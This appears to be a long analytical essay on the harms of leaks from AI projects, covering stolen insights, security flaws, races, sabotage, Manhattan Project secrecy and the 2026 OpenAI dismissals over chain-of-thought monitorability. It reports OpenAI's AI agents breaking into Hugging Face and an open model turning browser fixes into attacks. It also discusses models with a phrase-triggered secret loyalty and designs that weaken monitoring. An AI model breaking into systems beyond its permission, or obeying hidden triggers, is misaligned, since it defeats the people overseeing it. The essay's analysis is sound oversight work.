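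The participants worried most about leaks through people, including employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation or at conferences. They disagreed about how much security was worth its cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought measures such as soundproofed, shielded rooms were essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it. A workshop like this can identify plausible routes for a leak, but not how often anyone uses them. RAND also didn't estimate the damage from any particular theft or take a position on which insights developers should keep secret.

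### What a threefold improvement is worth

The value of a leaked insight can be roughly measured in time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Over a year, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which they round to three.

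Suppose an insight cuts the computing power a rival needs by a factor f, and the rival's own algorithms improve by a factor g each year. The insight then saves the rival

$$T = \frac{\ln f}{\ln g}$$

years of algorithmic progress. If both factors are three, T is one year. An insight worth a factor of 1.5 saves about four and a half months, and one worth a factor of ten saves about two years. Aschenbrenner guesses that the secrets American labs discover on the way to AGI could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power, which at this rate would be two to four years.

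A year of algorithmic progress amounts to less than a year of overall progress, because labs also buy more chips. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a rival that kept up with both trends would gain a factor of about 15 a year, so an insight that tripled efficiency would put it ahead by only ln 3 / ln 15 years, or about five months. A rival that couldn't get more chips would gain closer to the full year. If that rival's algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the same insight would save it 2.7 years. Leaked insights therefore save the most time for rivals that progress slowly on their own, as long as they have enough hardware to use them.

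These figures are probably too high for most leaks. The formula assumes that the rival doesn't already have the insight and wouldn't soon have found it. If another lab were going to publish the same technique in three months, the leak would give the rival only three months' extra use of it. The gains from different insights also don't always multiply, since two techniques may remove the same inefficiency. And the threefold rate comes from a period before AI systems did much AI research, so it may be a poor guide to a project in which they do most of it.

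### Capability details

A capability detail is a fact about what an AI system can do, such as a test score or a report that the system can find flaws in a certain kind of software. A recipient can learn from it which research is worth pursuing, but they still need all the chips, data and staff to do that research.

Knowing that an approach works can be valuable even without the method. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published impressive results but hid the model's raw reasoning and most of the training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable scores on several tests, and published its method. It is hard to know how much the o1 announcement helped DeepSeek, which may already have been working on the idea. But four months is a short time to reproduce a result when OpenAI had revealed little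 more than that it was possible.

Nobody can undo the disclosure of a capability, but the information becomes less useful to rivals after the date when the developer would have announced it anyway. A leak is therefore more useful to them if it comes from a classified project that had planned no announcement.

Leaked capability details could also be more useful to everyone else than weights or algorithms. If a system can break into the software that hospitals use, hospitals need to know that someone may soon attack them with a similar system. A leaker could warn them without describing any of the software's flaws. According to AISI, the gap between private and downloadable models gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get equally capable systems without the safeguards. Hospitals can use that time only if they know such systems are coming. Some details are harder to categorize. For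 example, whether a system reasons in text that people can read bears on both its safety and its design.

### Security weaknesses

Knowing a weakness in a project's security can be more useful than any single secret, because someone who uses it to get in can take the rest. The RAND participants thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Other weaknesses would be useful only to a government with the people and equipment to exploit them.

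A leak of security details is the one kind of technical leak that the project can often reverse, by changing a password or repairing a program so that the leaked description becomes useless. But it has to discover the leak and make the repair before anyone breaks in, and it can't recover what an intruder has already copied. AI is making it harder to make repairs in time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 experiment with the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

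An AGI project might also hold a large collection of weaknesses in other people's software, because its own systems would be good at finding them. The NSA had such a collection, and in August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the agency. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and could spread from one computer to the next.

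The following month WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files for ransom, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June 2017 NotPetya, which the same governments attributed to the Russian military, used EternalBlue and another stolen tool. It began as an attack on Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

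The Shadow Brokers case shows how much harm a technical leak can do, but it is weak evidence about whistleblowers. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. They may have been foreign intelligence officers, they tried to auction some of the files, and no evidence has shown that their source was a whistleblower. The leaks revived an argument about whether the NSA should have kept the Windows flaw secret for so long, but a leaker could have started that argument without publishing a working tool.

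The leak also wasn't the only cause of the damage. Microsoft had issued a fix in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, but many of the victims hadn't installed it. NotPetya first entered many networks through a Ukrainian accounting program, and could also spread by stealing passwords. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of some NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared, so some of the leaked material wasn't new to that group. North Korea's hackers, however, had probably never had a tool like EternalBlue.

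### How much harm a leak adds

Only the harm that wouldn't have happened without the leak counts against the leaker. This can be much less than the total harm people do with the leaked information if others already had it or would soon have discovered it.

Suppose somebody leaks a model that is good at hacking, six months before criminals could have downloaded an equally good one. Criminals use it to do $10 million of damage a month for the first six months, while defenders prepare, and $5 million a month after that. Over two years, the total is $150 million. If the model had not leaked and the developer had warned defenders straight away, criminals would have started six months later, against prepared targets, and done $90 million of damage in the same two years. The leak therefore added $60 million.

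Now suppose that the project would have told nobody. The criminals would still have started six months later, but against unprepared targets, and would have done $120 million of damage by the end of the two years. The leak then added only $30 million. The numbers are invented, but for any secret project, delaying the spread of a dangerous capability does less good if nobody uses the delay to prepare.

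The length of the delay is partly an empirical question. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It calculated this by taking each day's best open-weight model and finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Under a stricter test, which required the open-weight model to score higher than the older model, the gap was six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

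The gap in hacking ability is similar. AISI put it at four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February and about as capable overall as one from the previous December.

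These estimates may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and Epoch AI can't rank a model that too few public tests cover. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

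The gap might be much longer for a classified project. Developers of open-weight models can study frontier companies' products and train on their answers, a technique called distillation. If a project never released anything, these developers would have no answers to train on. They might also lack the chips to catch up, especially if the project had bought most of the supply.

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that, unless their secrets leaked, American labs would pull far ahead of open models because they had stopped publishing their advances. Two years later, the gap on Epoch AI's index was still only a few months. The secrets may have leaked, or other labs may have made the same discoveries or learned enough from the products. The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right. If rivals were relying on stolen secrets, better security would slow them down, and each later leak would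 do more harm.

### What rivals may already have

There is good evidence that outsiders have broken into AI companies, but much less evidence of what foreign governments have taken. A Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in late 2026 describes years of warnings by OpenAI employees that the company's security was lax. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. In 2023 a hacker got into its internal messages and took details about GPT-4. In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the main code repository.

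OpenAI disputes the most serious interpretation of this. It says that the 2023 hacker saw only message channels open to the whole company, that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the main store doesn't contain model weights. It has also begun moving more of its engineers to security work.

A criminal case from October 2026 shows how an insider might target conversations instead of files. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. Staff found it behind a television on 30 September, about two days after it was installed, and its contents were encrypted, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). According to court papers, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted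 to recruit him for an AI venture, and he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. He is presumed innocent, and the case may not be evidence of any government's intentions. But it fits the RAND participants' view that a valuable secret may be short enough to overhear.

The case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, is further along. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied files about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The files would mainly have helped someone build the computing system needed to train a frontier model. They did not include a finished model or, for the most part, techniques for making one smarter. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document from Ding's own Chinese company claiming it could "replicate and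 upgrade" Google's platform. The document was a pitch to investors, so it is poor evidence that the company could do this, and anyone who received the files would still have needed the chips.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and in September he received a sentence of one day less than a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. The case shows that an employee could copy confidential files for about a year, but not that China's government was behind it.

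None of these incidents shows that a foreign state has the weights of a frontier model. The lab employees who told Harris and Harris that states regularly steal weights may be right, but they were anonymous, and outsiders can't check what they said. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumes that China downloads all American AI research and code every night, but he acknowledges that this is a guess.

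Even if Andreessen were right that China already has this material, publishing it would help criminals and less capable governments, much as the leaked EternalBlue exploit helped North Korea. His claim therefore wouldn't justify a leaker in releasing it to the whole world.

A leaker would take an even greater risk by assuming that China already had a classified project's secrets. The project's security would probably be better than OpenAI's, so rivals would be less likely to already have its secrets. The project might also be years ahead of anything rivals could download. Both differences would increase the harm a technical leak added.

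## Harms from leaks that contain no technical secrets

A governance leak can do damage even though it gives a rival nothing it could use to build or run an AGI. Rival governments, the project's leaders and the public all act on what they believe about the project, and true information can lead them to act badly.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or help someone cause it. He listed more than thirty types but did not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. His list therefore shows how a leak might do harm, but not how much harm it would do.

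Leaked weights are what Bostrom calls a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. A governance leak is more likely to create an idea hazard, in which a general idea is enough for a skilled person to work out the rest. His example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when publicity draws people to something they could already have found. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. For example, a government that raids a newspaper over a leaked memo may convince a rival that the memo is genuine.

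A recognition hazard arises when people privately know something but can carry on as before as long as nobody acknowledges it in public. Suppose a foreign leader knows from his spies about an American AGI project but would rather not start an expensive programme of his own. Once newspapers report the project, his generals may demand a response. Publication can therefore change what a government does even if the government learns nothing new from it.

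### Faster races

News of a secret AGI project would suggest to other governments that American officials consider AGI achievable. News that the project was months from success would be more alarming, since a rival might think it had to catch up quickly or accept a permanent disadvantage. The rival could respond by spending more, buying more chips, or testing its own systems less.

Less testing would probably be the most dangerous of these responses. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and data company founder Alexandr Wang of Scale AI argue that officials in a close race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of their AI if the alternative seemed to be defeat. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

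Governments can feel this pressure without learning any technical details. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans learned little from it about building better rockets, but Bostrom describes the Apollo programme as a direct response to the embarrassment. A leaked memo would be less dramatic than a satellite, and a rival might suspect that it was exaggerated or forged.

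Some leaks could slow a race. If a memo showed that the project's own scientists feared losing control of their system, a rival's scientists would have a reason to check theirs. If a memo showed that the project was two years behind schedule, the rival would have more time to be careful.

### Sabotage

A rival that couldn't catch up might try to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no major power can safely let another build superintelligence, because the builder could either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either prospect gives other states a reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, and the expectation of sabotage should deter states from attempting such a project.

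The sabotage might start with covert tampering, such as corrupting a training run or extorting an insider into altering the weights. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants could follow, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered similar action to cripple China's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues list ideological leaks among the problems that information security has to prevent. They also expect sabotage if any rival believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk, and a leak could create that belief. In a passage on fortified data centres, they warn that rumours alone can cause fear, and a genuine document would be more convincing than a rumour.

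A simple calculation shows when a leak could lead to an attack. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a probability q that the project will soon bring disaster on it, at a cost of H. Sabotage would cost C, including the risk of retaliation, and would prevent the disaster with probability s. The rival then expects to gain from sabotage if

$$q\,s\,H > C$$

If H is 100, C is 20 and s is 0.5, the rival gains from an attack once q exceeds 40%. A leak that raised its estimate of q from 30% to 50% could cause an attack, but one that raised it from 5% to 20% would not. A rival whose estimate was already 60% had reason to attack before the leak. These numbers are invented, and governments don't calculate this precisely. But on this reasoning, a leak is most dangerous when the rival is nervous and poorly informed.

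Sabotage may not always be a harm. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff could delay superintelligence and prevent many accidents, so by their reasoning an attack that stopped a reckless project might do good. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats deterrence as promising, but points out that it risks military escalation and would probably slow AI progress without halting it. If projects became very hard to hack, the threat would rest on missile strikes alone, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

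Openness might also prevent an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying to decide whether a project is dangerous. A leak that corrected a rival's exaggerated fear could help in the same way, though the rival might reasonably suspect that the government had planted the leak.

A governance leak could also help a saboteur choose targets. A foreign intelligence service could use a leaked organisation chart to find the few people worth bribing or threatening. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) accepts that leaks can endanger individuals and argues that leakers ought therefore to edit what they release.

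### The Manhattan Project's secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, is the best historical test of what a government gains by hiding a project's existence. President Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" when he authorized it in March 1942. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat this as an order to conceal that there was any secret at all.

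Soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were trying to build a fission weapon. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, explains that Moscow had assumed such a weapon was a distant prospect until these reports changed its mind. The reports were an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov reached the same conclusion without spies. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and inferred that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. He also sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to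 him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, so the inference may have changed nothing.

Other scientists could make similar inferences. In early 1945, seven visitors from India asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had worked out on their own what the Americans were doing.

The leaders of a secret project may overestimate how much a rival would learn from a public leak, because they don't know what the rival's spies have already taken. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) describes more than 1,500 cases in which classified information from the Manhattan Project reached unauthorized people, mostly through carelessness. Investigators also traced some alarming sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from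 a Bible college in Chicago. Soviet agents had penetrated the project, but an internal history written in 1944 claimed that prompt investigation had stopped spies from passing on anything substantial, according to *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014).

The secret held much better in Washington. Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders feared Congress because it could have cut off the money or forced a public debate, whereas Germany probably couldn't have stopped the bomb by learning about it. A few congressional leaders knew about the project and helped hide its funds in larger spending bills, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorized $800 million for the bomb in 1944 without realizing it.

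Members of Congress who asked about the Manhattan Project did not get answers. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel wrote to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, about a rumour that scientists were breaking down the atom and that a barrel of the product could keep Berlin burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the project's budget and make the rumours public unless Stimson told him the truth. Stimson refused, and Engel eventually gave way. Stimson also persuaded Senator Harry Truman to drop an inquiry into the project's spending.

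If an official had told a newspaper in 1943 that the Army was building an atomic bomb, Soviet leaders would have learned little, but the story might have persuaded Hitler's government to try harder to build its own. Germany seems not to have known about the American project, since German physicists held in England at first doubted the news of Hiroshima. Even with more effort, Germany probably couldn't have finished a bomb before it lost the war, because its programme never got far. The leak would also have had a benefit, since Americans could have debated the bomb two years before their government used it.

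The physicist Niels Bohr thought secrecy would cause a nuclear arms race. In a secret memo in July 1944, while he was advising the Manhattan Project, he argued that only openness between countries could prevent one. He met Roosevelt and Churchill but persuaded neither, so nobody knows whether openness would have worked.

### Would rivals race anyway?

In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo writes that he used to believe announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now expects them to race about as hard as they can whatever the Americans reveal, and he expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also thinks project leaders will exaggerate the harm from openness, since a rival can't do much with a safety argument.

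The Manhattan Project supports his claim about spying better than his claim about racing. Stalin knew about the American project for years without making a Soviet bomb a high priority. He started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and in September 1944 Kurchatov, its scientific director, was still pleading for more support, according to the Wilson Center. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* describes the bombing of Japan as the event that compelled the Soviet Union to step up its research and spying. The war with Germany explains part of the delay, but public proof that the bomb worked had an effect that years of secret reports had not.

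A leaked memo would be much weaker proof than Hiroshima was. China may also have less room to speed up than the Soviet Union had, because its companies are only months behind the best American models. But the Chinese government could still do far more than encourage private labs. It could launch an emergency programme of its own, and a credible leak might persuade it to.

Kokotajlo's reply is weaker when the rival is another American company, because companies don't have China's spies. A competitor might learn from a leak that an approach works, or use the news to persuade investors to pay for more chips. Rumours would probably reach it anyway, since AI researchers talk and change jobs, but investors can dismiss a rumour as hype. A genuine memo is harder to dismiss, so it is useful to a company raising money for the same reason it is useful to Congress. Developers of open models could benefit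 in the same way, and they would release what they built to everyone.

Terrorists and criminal gangs probably wouldn't learn of a classified project by spying, so the claim that rivals already know about it doesn't apply to them. But they couldn't train an AGI, and reading about an ignored warning wouldn't help them. A governance leak should therefore encourage racing most among competitors that have enough chips and staff to race but no good source inside the project. If the government had already absorbed the leading labs or bought most of the chips, there might be few such competitors left in the country.

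Officials who predict harm from a leak are often wrong. Delmas cites the Pentagon Papers, which the government claimed would endanger troops in Vietnam, and notes that no evidence ever supported this claim. But those papers described decisions that were several years old. A leak about an ongoing project could affect what rivals do next, and if a rival sped up in secret, there would be little public evidence of it.

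### How leaders might react

The leaders of an AGI project could respond to a leak by correcting the problem it exposed or by making the next problem harder to discover. In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer suspects that in the long run whistleblowing may only cause governments to hide their secrets more carefully and watch their employees more closely.

Walzer offers no data for this, but Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. After the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of its interest-rate meetings, members voiced less dissent and the quality of the debate seems to have fallen. The Fed chose to publish its transcripts, but people who expect a leak have the same reason to be careful about what they say and write. A safety researcher might phone the director instead of sending a memo, and if the director ignored the warning,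 there would be no document to prove it.

The director could also show test results to five people instead of fifty. That would make another leak less likely, but it would reduce the chance that somebody noticed a mistake in the tests. Kokotajlo already expects the White House to be reluctant to admit outside experts, and a recent leak would give it a better excuse to keep them out.

Employees who leaked nothing might suffer too. Bostrom uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for the danger that a person's knowledge will make them a target. After the New York Times exposed the warrantless wiretapping programme in 2005, the FBI looked for the source. In 2007 its agents searched the homes of Bill Binney and several others who had complained about the NSA to the Pentagon's inspector general years earlier. Prosecutors never charged Binney. Other employees could easily have concluded that a lawful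 complaint would make them suspects after the next leak. Reports in 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed employees, and that staff feared speaking to outsiders, suggest private labs can have a similar problem.

A leak would do less of this damage in a project that was already extremely secretive. If the government adopted Aschenbrenner's design, employees would work under constant monitoring from the first day, and the leadership would have few restrictions left to add. Some new restrictions would also be worth having because they would protect the weights. Governments sometimes respond to leaks with more openness, too. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA tightened its controls on staff, but Congress also required the government to publish more of the surveillance court's important opinions.

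### Lost trust

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained that the people behind the Pentagon Papers leak wanted to undermine Americans' confidence in their government and make other countries doubt its reliability. Delmas agrees that such leaks damage public trust but doesn't think the loss is always a harm. In her view, trust is worth having only if people have good reasons for it. If a leak shows that officials are corrupt or incompetent, they lose only trust they didn't deserve, and exposing their failures may make the institution more trustworthy.

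This is a good reply as long as people lose no more trust than the facts warrant. Delmas acknowledges that distrust can spread from one official to a whole agency, and from there to other agencies. After a scandal in an AGI project, people might stop believing a government testing centre that had no part in it. If the centre later warned hospitals about a dangerous model, some might ignore it.

A true document can also give a false impression. Suppose a director receives 50 written safety warnings, acts on 49 and overrules one. If a leaker publishes only the memo about the overruled warning, many readers will assume that the director usually overrules them. The director could release the other 49 only if they contained no technical secrets. Even the full record might not excuse the director, since overruling a single warning could cause a disaster.

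Even justified distrust can do harm. Bostrom's norm hazard is the risk that information will disrupt the shared expectations that support good behaviour. People tend to be more honest when they think others are honest, so news of real cheating can encourage more of it. Engineers at another lab who read that the national project had skipped its safety tests might decide that testing carefully is foolish. Delmas's reply doesn't cover this, because the engineers would be right to distrust the project. Whether the norm survived might depend on whether the government removed the director responsible, since the engineers could then learn from the same leak that skipping tests ends careers.

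## Whether facts about governance can be told without technical secrets

Governance leaks and technical leaks are easy to define separately but harder to tell apart in actual documents. It helps to sort accusations by whether someone can state and prove them without helping anyone build, run or attack the system. An accusation is separable if someone can do both, mixed if they can safely state it but can't safely prove it, and inseparable if even stating it would give that help.

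### Eight accusations

| Accusation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The director ordered staff to use the system to spy on opposition politicians | Separable | The written order proves it, and the order names people, not techniques. |
| The director ignored a safety warning | Separable | The warning's conclusion, its date and the director's reply are enough. |
| The director lied to a legislative committee about security incidents | Separable | The committee already has the testimony, so a dated record of one hidden incident contradicts it. |
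| The director suppressed a test result | Mixed | Anyone can safely report that the model failed, but the logs that prove it may show how to draw out the dangerous behaviour. |
| Someone built a secret loyalty into a model | Mixed | Naming the person it serves is safe, but the phrase or training data that proves it could help others exploit the loyalty. |
| A new design makes the model harder to monitor | Mixed | The loss of monitoring is safe to report, but the design may also make models cheaper or more capable. |
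| The project has left a security flaw unrepaired | Inseparable until the repair | Even a vague report tells thieves that there is something to find. |
| The project hid a cheap trick that gives small labs a dangerous capability | Inseparable | Explaining what the project hid means passing on the trick. |

OpenAI provides a real example of an ignored warning. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats. According to the letter, two employees had told executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule. Nobody could build a model from this information.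 Knowing that the monitoring was weak might have helped a hacker before July, but by late October OpenAI was already describing new monitors.

The danger of leaking a suppressed test result depends on the test. If testers asked whether the model would lie about its own mistakes, a reader might learn very little from the logs. If they asked it to help design a pathogen, the transcript that proves the failure could contain the design. A one-line summary, such as "failed seven trials out of ten, against a limit of one", avoids this problem but is easier to forge.

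The evidence for a secret loyalty can be even more dangerous. Suppose a military model obeys the director whenever a message contains a certain phrase. An expert would need the phrase to demonstrate the loyalty, and anyone else who learned it might be able to command the model. But if the director had emailed the engineers an order to insert the loyalty, the email would be strong evidence on its own, and a leaker could make the accusation without revealing the phrase. So whether misconduct can be exposed without technical secrets depends on which documents exist as well as on the type of misconduct.

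Security researchers normally report an unrepaired flaw privately to the software's maker, then publish it after a repair or a deadline, often 90 days. This works badly if the accusation is that the director knows about the flaw and refuses to repair it. After a repair, an insider can safely reveal that the flaw stayed open for eight months. The director may then lose their job, but the disclosure comes too late to prevent a theft during those months.

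Facts about governance are hardest to separate from technical secrets when the secret is a simple trick, because there is so little detail to remove. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that valuable insights are often compact and easy to pass on, so a skilled reader may need only the name of the technique.

### Proof and safety

An accusation without evidence is easy to deny. When some of the evidence would also reveal dangerous technical secrets, an insider who leaves it out may fail to persuade anyone, but including it may do more harm than the misconduct.

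In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of advanced AI. It asked for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter's charges against the companies as thin. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a response from a research centre at Northwestern University, complained that the signatories had written about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers. The signatories said those agreements prevented them from saying more.

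Kokotajlo, one of the organizers, made one specific complaint in a newspaper interview. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later that month conceded that it had tried an early version in Bing before a joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test.

A page of the board's minutes could have settled this without revealing anything about how GPT-4 worked. The signatories may not have been allowed to share such evidence, but it could have existed. Officials who claim that nobody can prove an accusation without revealing technical secrets are probably wrong about a skipped approval, though they may be right about a hidden loyalty.

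A rough calculation shows how much the technical details might add. If a reader thinks an accusation has probability p of being true, and then sees evidence that is R times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false, the new probability P satisfies

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = R\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose an editor initially thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being true. An anonymous allegation with R = 4 raises this to about 17%. An allegation with a memo in which the director admits the problem might have R = 50, which raises it to about 72% instead. Adding the full test logs might increase R to 60, which raises the probability only to 76%. These values of R are invented, but they illustrate how the logs may add little proof and a lot of danger when a good memo exists. Without a memo, the logs may be the only way to get far beyond 17%.

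The director has a similar difficulty, because an innocent director may be unable to release the test results that would show it, and a guilty one can pretend the same. One solution is for a trusted body to read everything and publish only its conclusions. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members could examine classified evidence, did roughly this with the NSA's phone records. This works only if the director cannot refuse the body access and the public believes its conclusions.

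### Harmless fragments

People can sometimes work out a secret by combining facts that reveal little individually. Intelligence officers call this the mosaic theory. Flerov's inference from the lack of fission papers in American physics journals is an extreme example. Under the American classification order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection.

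Suppose a rival knows that an AGI project has found a much cheaper way to train models, and can think of 64 possible explanations. An insider reveals that the project has stopped buying a certain kind of data, which rules out half of them. The insider can reasonably claim to have revealed very little, but six independent facts that each halve the list would leave only one explanation. Real clues overlap and some are false, so the rival would need more than six.

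Between 1964 and 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how far public information could take someone. It hired a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design that experts judged credible, but it took a great deal of work, and building a bomb would have taken much more.

AI tools probably make this kind of inference cheaper. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had language models guess traits such as location, income and sex from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model identified the city as Paris, though models were unreliable on harder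 puzzles of this kind.

Neither experiment tested anything like reconstructing a secret training method, which is much harder than guessing where somebody lives. A rival would also have to discard many plausible wrong answers. But AI research may be unusually vulnerable to this kind of reconstruction. A rival with similar fragments of information about a new bomb would still need uranium, whereas a rival AI project can try out many candidate methods on small models and have AI systems do much of that work.

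The mosaic argument has no obvious limit. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court accepted that the agency could withhold apparently trivial information because it might help someone work out the identity of a source. A project's director could use the same reasoning to hide a staff list, a budget or the date of an ignored warning, and would sometimes be right that releasing it could help a rival. An insider in one compartment usually can't tell what other information a rival already has, and the officials who can tell have their own reasons to keep the warning secret.

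### The OpenAI dismissals

In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute about what counts as a technical secret. They were accused of mishandling company information under OpenAI's own rules, not of leaking classified information.

The dispute grew out of a concern about monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what an AI system is doing and why. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, which developers read to catch misbehaviour. In 2025 Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a paper that urged companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, as were leaders at OpenAI and its main competitors. By the summer of 2026, Balesni, Korbak and Wang all worked at OpenAI.

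*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. That summer, employees at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt, and then sent him a version without company secrets.

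Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was investigating the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's agreement and had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. He used both Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and the company's own system.

On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, but meant that the model would show less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October,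 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

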